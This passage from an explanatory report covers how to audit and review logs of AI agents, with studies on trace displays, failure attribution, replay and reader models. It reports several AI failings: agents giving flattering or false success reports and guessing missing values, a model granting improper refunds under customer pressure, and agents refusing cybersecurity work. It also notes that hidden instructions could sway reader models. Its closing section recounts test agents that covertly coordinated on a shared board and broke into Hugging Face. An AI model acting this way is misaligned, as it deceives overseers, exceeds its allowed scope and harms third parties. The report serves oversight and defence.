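3. Later, an auditor with all the keys moves a 64-token window through the text, scores how well each stretch fits each agent's pattern, and looks for places where the best match changes.

With four to six agents, the method assigned 82 to 87 percent of tokens to the right agent. Language models given the text but not the keys got less than 33 percent right. Redacting names and contact details made little difference, but replacing a tenth of the passages with unmarked text lowered accuracy by 5.6 percentage points.

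Finding the agent responsible for a failure was much harder. When the researchers removed the agents' names from the transcripts, a small model identified the right agent in 21.5 to 24.5 percent of cases with the hidden pattern, and in 0 to 4.2 percent without it. With the names left in, it was right in only 33 to 54 percent of cases with the pattern. The experiments didn't cover an attacker who tries to remove or forge the pattern.

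The method requires control over how the model chooses its words, which customers of hosted models usually don't have. It would also add almost nothing in the invoice case. There was only one agent, and its closing report, "Updated bank details as requested by supplier", is only seven words, much shorter than the 64-token window. The report doesn't include the account number or any approval, so no later analysis of it could recover them. Without the log, the company would have to rely on its mailbox, accounts system and bank statements, none of which contains the agent's context.

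## Making a single run readable and finding the step that went wrong

Even when the log survives, someone has to read it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tests how well people do this in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out requests in a web browser and displays its plan, a short text for every action, and screenshots.

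### What readers miss

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time and could correct the agent or take over the browser. Many of the final results were still wrong:

| Task | Wrong results | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Add a pizza to an online cart | 1 of 9 | The log listed an item that never reached the cart |
| List every tuna appetizer on a recipe site | 5 of 10 | The agent didn't scroll down to the appetizers |
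| Compare annual passes with daily tickets at an aquarium | 10 of 12 | The agent guessed a child's ticket price that it couldn't find |

In six attempts, the agent guessed the price. Three of the participants in those attempts noticed, but none of them worked out the right answer. In the pizza task, the log showed three items added, and the participant believed it, although the cart contained two. Reading the log more carefully wouldn't have helped, because the mistake was visible only on the shop's page.

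Participants found the traces long and repetitive, and several looked mainly at the final answer. This saves time, but Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that closing reports leave out most of an agent's actions. Participants also didn't always check the problems they noticed. One saw that the agent hadn't used the aquarium's official website, and said, "I'm just gonna trust it."

In the second study, participants judged finished runs with the help of three kinds of summary, which the researchers made by hand:

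- A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order.
- A cited summary explained the answer and linked its phrases to screenshots.
- A specification listed what had to be true for the answer to be correct, along with the assumptions the agent had made.

Participants recognized 39 percent of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52 percent with the cited summary and 65 percent with the specification. The specification also took the longest, about 525 seconds per task, compared with 390 for each of the others. Participants used each design on different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. But when participants accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable, and a flowchart shows little besides the process.

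The invoice run would also look reasonable as a flowchart: read email, read invoice, update supplier, create payment. A specification would include the line "a person approved the change of bank details", marked as unmet. However, this works only if whoever writes the specification still has the approval rule. A model that compiled the specification from the agent's compacted context would leave that line out, and every remaining line could be marked as met.

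For the third study, the researchers added a specification to the full trace and linked each requirement to the relevant steps and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the ordinary display and four with the new one. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and averages in the paper.

| Measure | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
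| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

With the new display, people caught errors faster but didn't catch more of them, and those who missed an error were more confident. The green ticks may be partly responsible, because the researchers filled in the specification from the agent's account. A requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met therefore also got a tick. At the invoice company, the tick for approval should come from the approval system.

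### Why other studies found larger gains

In *AgentStepper*, Hutter and Pradel (2026) compared a debugger they had built for coding agents with raw logs in a text editor. Six participants used the debugger and six others used the logs. They first had 25 minutes to answer 14 questions about one run, and the median scores were 67 percent with AgentStepper and 64 percent with the logs. Participants then had 12 minutes each to find two faults in the software around other agents. AgentStepper's users succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, after the researchers excluded one person who already knew those agents, and the log users succeeded in 2 of 12. AgentStepper's users reported much less frustration, 2.4 out of 7 compared with 5.4.

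Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *From Watching to Steering*, found a larger improvement with VibeTrace, which draws a coding agent's run as a diagram. They wrote one multiple-choice question about each of ten excerpts from real sessions. Twenty participants saw five excerpts as ordinary logs and five in VibeTrace. With VibeTrace, correct answers rose from 76 to 95 percent, and the average time fell from 99.7 to 44.0 seconds.

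The studies probably disagree because their readers had different tasks. Yan and colleagues asked about an excerpt that contained the answer, and VibeTrace marks failed actions in red. The Magentic-UI participants had to decide whether an answer was true, which often depended on an assumption that the trace did not mark as an error.

AgentStepper helped with one of the two faults by showing evidence that was missing from the log. A tool had reported success although its change never reached the code. AgentStepper saves the code after every tool call and shows what changed, so its users could see that nothing had changed. For the invoice agent, a similar tool could show the supplier's record before and after each update.

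Each of these studies is too small to settle how much a better display helps. For each fault in the AgentStepper study, three of five people succeeded with the tool and one of six without it. Chance would produce a gap at least that large in the tool's favor about one time in five. Hutter and Pradel report the differences as statistically significant, but one or two different answers could have changed that result.

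The third Magentic-UI study can't rule out a gain in accuracy. The estimated gain was 0.18 standard deviations, with a 95 percent interval from −0.52 to 0.94, which includes both a moderate loss and a large gain. The VibeTrace result is firmer, because every participant used both formats and each format received 100 answers. But it comes from ten excerpts, and the people who built the tool also wrote the questions.

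Longer runs are harder to judge, and the evidence about them comes mostly from interviews. For *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 researchers and engineers whose agents worked for between a few minutes and more than 19 hours. All 12 had difficulty reconstructing what an agent had decided and why. One discovered by accident that an agent had limited an experiment to 20 samples instead of 2,000. Another confirmed that the agent had followed the plan, but later found a coding error that affected the result.

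Suh and colleagues then compared their workspace, Atlas, with an ordinary chat window and list of files by having 14 people review long runs with both. Participants reported that Atlas made the agent's decisions clearer and reviewing less demanding. These are impressions, though, and the Magentic-UI results show that people can feel more confident without judging better.

### Grouping entries into stages

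The simplest alternative to a chronological log is to group the entries by the part of the task they belong to. VibeTrace sorts a coding agent's actions into 12 kinds, such as reading, writing, asking for permission and compacting the context. It divides the run into cards, one for each subtask or helper agent. Each action appears on a card as a symbol whose size shows how long it took and whose opacity shows how many tokens it used. Clicking a symbol opens the original log entry.

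One participant in a separate trial of VibeTrace used the cards to find out why an agent had failed to produce a web page. Three actions were marked red. The first was a refused web search, which did no harm because later searches worked. The other two were attempts to save text, which failed because the agent didn't have permission to write files. The red symbols led the participant to the right part of the run, but the missing permission had no symbol of its own because it wasn't an action. The invoice run would have no red symbols to guide the user.

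AgentStepper keeps every step but uses a language model to summarize each event in one sentence. The model also receives the previous event so that the summary can focus on what changed. The reader can open the full message, which is worth doing for any step that matters, because a summary can drop a rule here, as it can during compaction.

Atlas also shows the paths an agent didn't take. It draws the run as a tree, with the user's goal at the root and branches for the directions the agent pursued, postponed or ruled out, and it gives a reason for each ruled-out branch. For the invoice agent, a ruled-out branch might be labelled "ask finance first", though the reason beside it would still be only the agent's own account.

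### Reconstructing which steps used which data

Stages tell a reader what the agent was working on, but not where a particular value came from. A provenance graph does this by linking each action to the data it used and produced. If the harness recorded those links during the run, as in the transfer records described earlier, software can draw the graph directly. Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTTRAILS*, try to rebuild it afterwards from an ordinary log:

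1. The software creates one node for each tool call and one for each piece of data that a call returned.
2. It collects the identifying strings in each piece of data, such as file names, web addresses and record numbers.
3. When a later call's arguments contain one of those strings, it draws an exact link from the data to the call.
4. It stores looser matches, such as shared search terms or column names, as candidates.
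5. A language model proposes corrections to the graph. The software accepts only those that refer to existing nodes and run forward in time.

The graph makes an exact link between an earlier piece of data and a later call when at least one of the data's identifying strings appears among the references in the call's arguments. It keeps exact links, candidates and the model's corrections separate, so a reviewer can tell how much to rely on each.

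Suppose the software treats account numbers as identifying strings in the invoice run. The number ending in 7730 appears in both the email and the arguments of "update supplier", so the software creates an exact link between them. The invoice has a different account number and shares only the supplier's name with the update, so it would be a candidate. The exact link shows where the account number came from, which was the finance director's first question, without anyone having to read the whole log.

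The provenance graph has no exact link for the line "finance has confirmed the new account" or for the missing rule. Such a graph traces values well, but it is poor at showing what persuaded the agent or what the agent lacked.

Wu and colleagues demonstrate AgentTrails on a physics calculation and an analysis of genetic data, but they don't compare it with people reading logs. They have marked 234 dependencies by hand in ten traces to measure how many links the software gets right, but they haven't finished that evaluation.

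### Working backward from a claim

A reviewer often starts with a sentence in the closing report and wants to know what supports it. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) organizes the record around that question. Its software runs beside a coding agent and copies the agent's transcript unchanged. Ordinary code then divides the transcript into records and marks any part that is missing or unrecognized.

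A second agent groups these records into units of work, and the units into phases such as inspecting, executing and validating. It also adds six kinds of link:

| Link | Meaning |
|---|---|
| frames | A requirement or plan sets the context for later work |
| uses | A step takes a file or other item as input |
| produces | A step creates or changes an item |
| informs | A result shapes a later step |
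| checked_by | A later step tests a change or result |
| supports | Evidence justifies a claim or a choice |

Only the copied records are strictly evidence. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the groups and links are a model's interpretation, so their interface also logs the second agent's model calls. A reviewer can use these logs to find out whether an odd link reflects a mistake by the first agent or by the software that drew the graph.

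In the invoice case, the email would have a "supports" link to the claim "Updated bank details as requested by supplier", even though nobody has verified the sender. It would be more useful to know that the bank-details change has no "checked_by" link. A reviewer has to look for a missing link to notice it, so the display should list every change of bank details that lacks a check.

Kim and colleagues demonstrate LEDGER on two sessions, an analysis of air-quality data and a coding task. These show that the method can produce a readable graph, but not that reviewers catch more errors with it. The Magentic-UI results are a reason to test whether they do before relying on LEDGER.

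### Identifying the decisive step

Once a reader can follow a run, the next job is failure attribution, which means identifying the step that made the run go wrong and, when several agents worked together, the agent responsible. In 2025, researchers published two collections of labelled runs to measure how well language models can do this.

Shaokun Zhang, Ming Yin and colleagues built the first, Who&When, from failed runs of 127 multi-agent systems. Human experts labelled each run with one agent and one decisive step, which is the earliest step where replacing the agent's mistake with a correct action would have made the run succeed. A model reads the log and names an agent and a step, and the step is scored as correct only if it exactly matches the label. The best initial results were 53.5 percent for the agent and 14.2 percent for the step.

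TRAIL, by Darshan Deshpande and colleagues, tests whether a model can find every error in a trace instead of just one. Its annotators marked 841 errors in 148 traces and recorded the location and type of each. The best model at the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored about 11 percent when it had to identify both location and type correctly. The two collections use different tasks, so their scores don't show which is harder.

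Both sets of scores come from models that are now well over a year old, so they are best read as a record of past performance. Vineis and colleagues wrote in 2026 that models remain unreliable at diagnosing such failures, but they cite TRAIL itself as evidence.

Part of the difficulty may come from the log rather than the reader. In Shah and Kathrotia's test, described earlier, full transfer records made the same faults far easier to locate than tool calls alone did. But that test used planted faults, so its results aren't comparable with Who&When's scores on failures that arose naturally.

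The definition of a decisive step is also hard to apply. In the invoice run, the earliest candidate is R4, the compaction that lost the rule. But the harness did the compaction, and it is unclear how a label that names an agent should record that. If only the agent's own actions count, the decisive step is R5, the update without approval. Two careful annotators could choose different steps, and a company that fixed only the labeled step might leave the other fault in place.

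The definition also depends on what would have happened if the step had been different, which a person reading a log can only estimate. AgenTracer, another 2025 project, replaced some of these estimates with experiments. It corrected the action at one step of a failed run, let the run continue, and checked whether the run then succeeded. It also inserted faults into successful runs, so the location of the mistake was known in advance.

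### Testing a cause by replay

An investigator can do a similar experiment on a single suspicious action:

1. Restore everything the model had just before the action: the context, the tool descriptions, the model version and its settings.
2. Rerun the step several times without changing anything, and count how often the action recurs.
3. Change one thing, such as adding a missing rule, and rerun the step the same number of times.
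4. Compare the two counts.

The unchanged reruns are needed even though the original run already shows one outcome, because the original action might seldom recur under any conditions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich note that a model's answers can vary even at a temperature of zero, the setting that is supposed to remove randomness.

VibeTrace shows how rerunning an agent once with a change can mislead. Its users can return to an earlier step, add an instruction and let the agent continue from there, while the original path stays on screen for comparison. In an automated test, Yan and colleagues restarted failed coding runs with a hint to look for the root cause more carefully. If the new attempt passed, they used the two attempts to teach the agent a better method. This is a sensible way to collect lessons, but it doesn't show that the hint made the difference, because some of those runs might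 have passed on a second try without it.

AgentStepper has more of the controls that such an experiment needs. A developer can pause a live run before or after any model or tool call and edit the prompt, the model's response, the tool's arguments or the tool's result. Hutter and Pradel used it to help people find faults, but didn't measure how often an action recurred after a change.

The outside world will usually have changed since the original run. The invoice company's accounts system now holds the account ending in 7730, so an agent that repeated the task there would find nothing to update. The harness should return the saved results of the original tool calls, or use a test copy of the accounts system restored to its earlier state. Saved results work only while the new run follows the old one. If the agent asks finance a new question, there is no saved answer. The investigator can count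 this as a different outcome and stop, or write an answer and use the same one in every rerun.

Reruns also need safeguards against real side effects. Without them, rerunning the invoice case ten times could send ten payments. The test copy should accept and record the payment request but have no connection to the bank. The same applies to emails and messages to other agents.

An exact replay isn't always possible. If the provider has withdrawn the model, reruns on its successor show only how the successor behaves. If the context includes encrypted reasoning that the provider won't accept after an edit, the investigator should remove the reasoning from both the changed and the unchanged reruns so that the comparison is fair, although neither set will fully match the original run. If the action almost never recurs in the unchanged reruns, the setup has probably lost something that mattered.

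### Replaying the invoice run

The invoice company's operator starts just before R5, with a test copy of the accounts system that still holds the old account. In the first set of reruns, the context is the one the harness saved, without the rule about bank details. In the second, the operator adds the rule in its original words at the point where the summary should have kept it. In a third, the rule is still missing, and the operator deletes the email's line about finance having confirmed the account. These counts are invented:

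| Context | Agent pays the account ending in 7730 |
|---|---|
| As saved: no rule, line in the email | 9 of 10 reruns |
| Rule restored, line in the email | 1 of 10 reruns |
| No rule, line deleted | 4 of 10 reruns |

The first two rows together are strong evidence that the missing rule was a cause of the payment. There were ten payments in those 20 reruns. If the rule made no difference, nine or more of the ten would occur in the group without the rule only about once in 1,800 attempts. The size of the effect is much less certain because each group had only ten reruns. The true payment rate could be anywhere from about 55 to almost 100 percent without the rule, and from near zero to about 45 percent with it.

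The operator should also test whether the rule's content made the difference, rather than the extra text, by adding an unrelated rule of the same length instead, such as one about invoice numbering. If the agent still paid in about nine of ten reruns, the content of the bank-details rule probably made the difference.

The third row suggests, less clearly, that the line in the email mattered too. Chance alone would produce a difference of nine to four or more in that direction about three times in 100, so the operator should run more trials before drawing a conclusion. If the difference holds, the missing rule and the line in the email were both causes. The operator doesn't need to divide the blame between them so that it adds up to 100 percent, because either adding the rule or removing the line could have prevented the payment.

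The finance director can't learn from replay whether somebody approved the change by phone, or who sent the email. Replay also doesn't explain why the compaction dropped the rule. To find out, the operator would have to rerun R4 several times and count how many new summaries keep the rule. If nearly all of them keep it, the loss was bad luck, but if most drop it, other cases with long email threads are probably affected too.

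In the second row, the agent paid the new account once in ten reruns, even with the rule in its context. Restoring the rule after every compaction would therefore help, but the accounts system would still need a block.

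## Reviewing thousands of runs a day

The operator who replayed the invoice run already knew which run to examine, but on an ordinary day nobody does. At ten seconds an entry, a run of 60 entries takes ten minutes to read, so one reviewer can read about 48 of the day's 400 runs in eight hours and has to choose which. Reviewing only the runs that ended badly would miss the fraudulent payment, which ended with the status "success".

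### What final scores leave out

Researchers who test agents face the same difficulty, because most tests record only whether the final result was right. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examines what such scores leave out on τ-Bench Airline, a test in which an agent handles bookings for a simulated customer and must follow a written policy.

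The researchers collected runs by 13 models on the test's 50 tasks and first looked for tasks that nearly every agent failed. Two reader models (language models that read other agents' logs) then judged whether the agents had deserved to fail, and the researchers checked each task by hand. Half of the tasks were faulty. In nine, the official answer conflicted with the test's policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors.

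The usual score for this test, pass^5, estimates how often an agent would succeed on a task five times in a row. Without the 25 faulty tasks, the average rose from 20.8 to 40.0 percent, which implies that agents averaged about 1.6 percent on the faulty ones. Removing tasks that agents fail always raises the average, so the result depends on whether the manual check was right. A separate team at Amazon had also judged 20 of those 25 tasks faulty.

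A company choosing between models by score alone would also have missed a difference in how often they gave in to pressure from customers. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer presses the agent to break the policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade.

### A daily review in five stages

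The invoice company could review each day's runs in this order:

| Stage | What it might find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fixed rules check structured fields in every run | A change of bank details with no approval | Anything that has no field |
| 2. A reader model scores or summarizes every run | An email that urges the agent to skip a check | Details it overlooks, and false claims it accepts |
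| 3. Software groups similar runs | Twelve runs in which compaction dropped the same rule | A problem that occurs only once |
| 4. A person reads the flagged runs | Whether each flag is real | Bad runs that nothing flagged |
| 5. A person reads a random sample of the rest | Common problems that nobody thought to look for | Most rare problems |

Fixed rules run first because they take little compute and give the same answer every time. If the log had included an approval field, a rule could have flagged the 18,400-euro payment without a reader model.

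Rules work less well on free text. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that scored unexpectedly low on cybersecurity tasks, partly because it sometimes refused to do them. The researchers searched its messages for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", which found a few refusals but missed others because models refuse in many ways.

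They then gave a reader model four categories, ranging from no refusal to persistent refusal. The reader sometimes carried on with the task in the log instead of judging it, so they clarified its role in the prompt. They also widened one definition to cover agents that gave up and claimed the task was impossible.

As with the specifications described earlier, the reader model should get the rules and approvals from the company's own systems, not from the agent's compacted context.

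Grouping flags saves time in stage 4 because a reviewer who finds one cause behind six flags can deal with them together. But a reviewer shouldn't dismiss a whole group after reading one harmless case, since a fraudulent change of bank details can look much like a genuine one.

For stages 4 and 5, the company could mix flagged and random runs without telling the reviewer which are which. Dubois and colleagues recommend that people who check a reader model's work shouldn't see its verdicts first. Reviewing runs this way takes longer, because the reviewer can't go straight to the suspicious entry, so the company might do it for only some runs.

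### Summarizing the summaries

Some problems are visible only across many runs. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes how Anthropic looked for misuse of a feature that lets its Claude models operate a computer. A request to click a button on a website might come from someone testing the site or from a "click farm" that defrauds advertisers. A reviewer can rarely tell which from one request, but might be able to from several hundred by the same user.

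Their method, hierarchical summarization, works as follows:

1. A model condenses each interaction, which can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, into a few hundred. The summary covers what the user wanted and any effects in the real world.
2. A model reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and describes the overall pattern of use and any possible harm. It cites representative interactions.
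3. Using written definitions and examples, the model assigns the pattern to a level of harm, and people review the most worrying cases.

The prompt also includes an instruction to flag clearly harmful use that the definitions don't mention. This led the system to flag attempts to buy ingredients for explosives.

Anthropic's staff compared the first-stage summaries with the original interactions and rated 96 percent accurate enough and 98 percent complete enough to judge harm. A summary could pass with minor faults. The model used was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now well out of date.

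The second-stage summaries are harder to check. Reviewers read the summary first, and if they agreed that it suggested a violation, they opened the interactions it cited and a random sample of the user's other interactions. This is a good way to confirm a flag, but it can't show how many harmful users had harmless-looking summaries. Sumers and colleagues also measured the accuracy of the harm levels against the reviewers' judgments but didn't publish the figures.

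The invoice company could group its summaries by supplier or by the person who assigned the case. At 300 tokens each, a day's 400 summaries come to 120,000 tokens, which fit in the context window of many current models. The second stage might then detect that emails from five different suppliers used nearly the same sentence to say that finance had confirmed a new account.

It could do so only if the first stage had kept the sentence. If a run's summary reads "updated supplier details and paid invoice", the second stage has nothing to compare. The company should therefore specify what every summary must include, and copy account numbers and approvals into it directly from the structured fields.

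### Testing a pattern across every run

A summary that says an agent "often" loses a rule doesn't establish how often. Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues (2026), in *Insights Generator*, describe a system from the company Scale AI that tries to measure such patterns. It uses several agents with different roles:

1. "Scouts" read a sample of runs and propose hypotheses.
2. An "Orchestrator" decides which hypotheses to test.
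3. An "Investigator" turns one hypothesis into a question that it can answer for every run, such as "Did the summary keep the rule?" It then compares the answers between groups, such as successful and failed runs.
4. The report includes only hypotheses that an Investigator has confirmed, each with a count, the IDs of supporting runs, quotations and a suggested repair.

One finding concerned an agent that answered difficult exam questions. The agent had used Python for 112 of its wrong answers, and in 94 of those the code ran without an error but calculated the wrong thing. As in the invoice case, the tool's status was "success".

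For the invoice agent, a Scout might find that the rule about bank details disappeared in two cases with long email threads. An Investigator would then compare all the long threads with all the short ones. The compaction records list the constraints before and after each summary, so the Investigator could do this by counting fields, without using a model to interpret each run.

Manglik and colleagues tested whether Insights Generator's reports helped people and software repair agents. They mainly compared these reports with those from Claude Code, a coding agent, which used helper agents in similar roles but lacked Insights Generator's shared data tools.

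| Test | With Insights Generator | With the Claude Code report | Original agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 engineers repair a spreadsheet agent in 90 minutes | 57.4% of tasks passed | 43.2% | 27.0% |
| 16 engineers repair an agent for legal and financial work in two hours | 20.5% | 18.4% | 19.4% |
| 12 experts rate 23 findings from 1 to 5 | 4.25 | 4.22 | Not applicable |

The spreadsheet result is encouraging. A difference that large would occur by chance less than 2 percent of the time, and it held when any one participant was excluded. But everyone in a group used the same report, so one unusually good report could explain it. The other repair test found a small difference that chance could explain (p = 0.053), and the experts' ratings were nearly tied.

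Neither repair test included engineers without a report, so the gain over the original agent includes whatever the engineers would have achieved without one. That could be a large part of the gain, a separate experiment suggests. In it, a coding agent with no report and no logs repaired the spreadsheet agent and raised its score from just over 40 percent to an average of 78 percent across two trials. With Insights Generator's reports, the average was 84 percent.

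On the legal and financial tasks, the coding agent repeatedly revised its repair, and the researchers chose a version by its results on a separate set of tasks. The chosen version solved 28 of 144 test tasks when the agent used Insights Generator's reports, 39 when it had only the raw logs, and 35 when it had neither. Manglik and colleagues emphasize the best version from each series, which solved 42 with Insights Generator. But that series had seven rounds and the raw-log series had two, so it had more chances to produce a high score. Each result comes from a single trial, so small differences could be noise.

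They also asked language models to compare whole reports, and the models chose Insights Generator's in most comparisons. This is weaker evidence, because when the researchers removed findings that the cited runs didn't support, the models chose the unfiltered reports in 13 of 16 comparisons.

With Claude Opus 4.6, a report on about 300 spreadsheet runs cost $17, while one on 236 longer legal and financial runs cost $174. The invoice company could probably afford such an analysis every week. It would be too slow to stop a payment but could help the company decide which rule to add to stage 1.

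### Searching runs with Docent

Docent, from the research group Transluce, gives the reviewer more control over the questions. According to Transluce's *Docent Agent*, the system combines database-style queries over a collection of runs with a model's reading of individual transcripts, and cites the runs behind each claim. Transluce also provides tools for grouping runs, recording people's labels and turning a vague idea such as "cheating" into a step-by-step test that a reader model can apply.

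The best-known example comes from InterCode, a set of cybersecurity tasks. *Analyzing long agent transcripts* reports that Docent revealed some software packages were missing from the test environment. After the researchers installed them, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 68.6 to 78 percent. 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* describes a newer coding model that scored lower than its predecessor on the test Terminal-Bench. Docent traced the drop to time-outs, which affected 49 percent of the newer model's runs and 29 percent of the older model's.

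In both cases, people used the logs to find a cause that the score alone didn't show. Neither was a controlled test of whether reviewers find more with Docent than without it. Kirgis and colleagues did measure the accuracy of two reader models they ran in Docent.

### How often reader models are wrong

Error rates depend heavily on what the reader model has to do:

| Task | Compared with | Result |
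|---|---|---|
| Find the 25 faulty tasks in τ-Bench Airline | The researchers' manual check | GPT-5 found 23 and wrongly flagged 12 of the 25 sound tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 24 and wrongly flagged 9. |
| Recognize refusals in 400 samples | One researcher's labels | F1 score of 0.998 |
| Quote from the runs | The original text | 62.0% of quotations matched exactly for spreadsheet tasks, 41.2% for exam questions |
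| Report findings that the cited runs support | Another model's judgment | About 82% fully supported |

The F1 score, from Dubois and colleagues, combines the share of flags that are right with the share of real cases found. A perfect score is 1. Refusals are fairly easy to recognize, but judging whether a task is faulty requires comparing a policy, a database and an official answer. Checking whether an agent followed a payment rule is probably between the two in difficulty.

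The manual check isn't a perfect standard either. Kirgis and colleagues' labels matched the Amazon team's on 41 of 50 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5's on 40. Nine of Sonnet's flags were counted as wrong, but the Amazon team had also judged four of those tasks faulty, so some of the flags may have been right.

Using two reader models helps less than one might expect. GPT-5 also raised at least six of Sonnet's nine wrong flags. If both models make the same mistakes, their agreement adds little evidence that a flag is correct.

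Reader models are known to invent details. Dubois and colleagues observed them claiming that a log contained something that clearly wasn't there. The inexact quotations in Manglik and colleagues' audit may be paraphrases, but the researchers couldn't confirm that. Reader models can also accept an agent's claims too readily. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study, the small model accepted far more claims than hand coding supported.

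Missed rare events are much harder to measure. If one run in 1,000 is bad, a random test set of 400 will probably contain none, and a reader that never flags anything would look perfect. Dubois and colleagues recommend oversampling rare cases, adding artificial examples and checking runs that the reader didn't flag. Even a good result on a small set is uncertain, since Sonnet's one miss in 25 is consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 20 percent.

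There seem to be no published figures yet for how much the wording of a prompt changes a reader's verdicts on agent logs. Dubois and colleagues list variation between repeated runs and the effect of long transcripts as open questions. The choice of model matters, since GPT-5 and Sonnet disagreed on 10 of the 50 tasks with the same instructions. To measure the effect of wording, the company could give the reader the same 100 runs with two versions of the prompt and count how many verdicts change.

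### A link for every sentence

Each sentence in a summary should link to the log entries that support it, with an exact quotation where possible. Dubois and colleagues found that requiring citations reduces false claims. A link also lets a reviewer check a sentence in seconds.

Ordinary software should test the links before anyone reads the summary. It can check that each entry exists and contains the quotation, and return the summary to the model if either check fails. In Manglik and colleagues' audit, all 951 runs cited for the spreadsheet and exam tasks existed, but many quotations didn't match. On the legal and financial tasks, only 81.6 percent of citations were valid when the researchers limited spending to $10 a report.

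A sentence in a summary can link to a real record and still be false. Suppose the summary of the invoice run contains the sentence "Finance has confirmed the new account", with a link to record R2, the email. The record exists and contains those words, but the fraudster may have written them. The summary should read "The sender of the email claims that finance has confirmed the new account".

Reviewers also can't use links to find what a summary leaves out. Every sentence could have a correct citation even if the summary never mentions the change of bank details. The software can catch some omissions by requiring a sentence for every payment, approval and change of bank details in the log.

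A claim that something didn't happen, such as "Nobody approved the change", has no log entry to link to. It should link to a record of the search that found no approval, including the systems and dates the search covered.

### The arithmetic of 400 runs

Suppose that one run in 1,000 is bad, and that the reader model catches 90 percent of bad runs and wrongly flags 2 percent of good ones. For 400 runs a day:

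- Bad runs flagged: 400 × 0.001 × 0.90 = 0.36
- Good runs flagged: 400 × 0.999 × 0.02 = 7.99
- Share of flags that are real: 0.36 ÷ (0.36 + 7.99) = 4.3 percent

The reviewer would get about eight flags a day, with a real one roughly every three days. Nearly all the flags are false because good runs far outnumber bad ones. Even catching every bad run would raise the share of real flags only to 4.8 percent, whereas halving the rate of false flags would raise it to 8.3 percent.

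A false-flag rate of 2 percent may also be optimistic. Sonnet wrongly flagged 36 percent of the sound tasks in τ-Bench Airline. That was a different and harder job, but at the same rate the invoice company would get about 144 false flags a day, and reading them would take 24 hours.

Reading the eight flagged runs in full takes about 80 minutes. Reading a random sample of 20 more takes another 200 minutes, so the review takes nearly five hours a day instead of 67. Each day's random sample has about a 5 percent chance of including any particular bad run.

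Over 250 working days, the company would have about 100 bad runs, and the reader model would miss ten. The random samples would have about a 40 percent chance of including at least one of those ten. If the reviewer read 5,000 random runs in a year and found nothing wrong, the other unflagged runs could still plausibly include as many as 60 bad ones.

Random sampling works much better for common faults. If a change to the harness affected 5 percent of runs, a daily sample of 20 would include at least one affected run on 64 percent of days. The reviewer would probably find the fault within the week, even if nobody had written a rule for it.

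For rare and costly events, narrowing the search works better. Suppose half of the year's 100 bad runs involve one of the 300 changes of bank details, so that one in six runs in that group is bad. The same reader model would flag 45 bad runs and 5 good ones, making 90 percent of its flags correct. There are only one or two such changes a day, so a person could read all of them without the model.

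### Does a reader model only move the problem?

The company started with an agent whose work nobody could fully check, and now it has a second model whose work nobody can fully check either. Kirgis and colleagues take seriously the objection that a reader model can reintroduce the problems of the agent it judges, and that adding models to check each other could go on forever.

A reader model also poses risks that a human reader wouldn't. An email could contain a hidden instruction to mark the case as harmless, and the model might follow it. Anthropic keeps its summarization prompt secret partly to make such attacks harder. Dubois and colleagues cite evidence that models sometimes favour output from similar models, which is a reason to choose a reader from a different developer than the agent's.

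Kirgis and colleagues reply that reading a log for one specific behaviour is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps, so a model that is unreliable as an agent can still be a useful reader. Their own figures partly support this. Both models found nearly all the faulty tasks but also flagged many sound ones. Those false alarms are tolerable when half the tasks are faulty, but much less so when only one run in 1,000 is bad.

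The other reply is that reading every run would take too many people. At 400 runs a day, a company would need nine full-time reviewers, and few companies would pay for nine people to check one agent. At 4,000 runs a day, it would need more than 80. Without a reader model, most runs would therefore be checked only by the fixed rules.

A reader model is worth using on those terms, as long as the company treats its verdicts as suggestions about what to read first. The company shouldn't take the absence of a flag as evidence that a run complied with a rule.

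The company should also log the reader model's work, including its version, prompt and verdict on each run. If a fraudulent payment comes to light months later, an investigator can then find out whether the reader missed it or a person dismissed the reader's flag. Whenever the company changes the model or the prompt, it should repeat the test on runs that people have already labelled, because the old error rates may no longer apply.

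## Reconstructing the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face from its logs

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Unlike the invoice company, which knows whose agent made the payment, Hugging Face couldn't identify the agents.

The attack came from an OpenAI test of how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one, could find and exploit software flaws in a set of tasks called ExploitGym. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. It intended the agents to work in isolation, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them had worked out how to exchange messages on a shared board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. The attack ran from 9 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed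 it on 16 July, and OpenAI realized on 20 July that its own agents were responsible.

Hugging Face then reconstructed the events from the traces the agents had left on other people's machines, while Wijk and his colleagues, working inside OpenAI, did so from the agents' transcripts.

### Working from outside the agents

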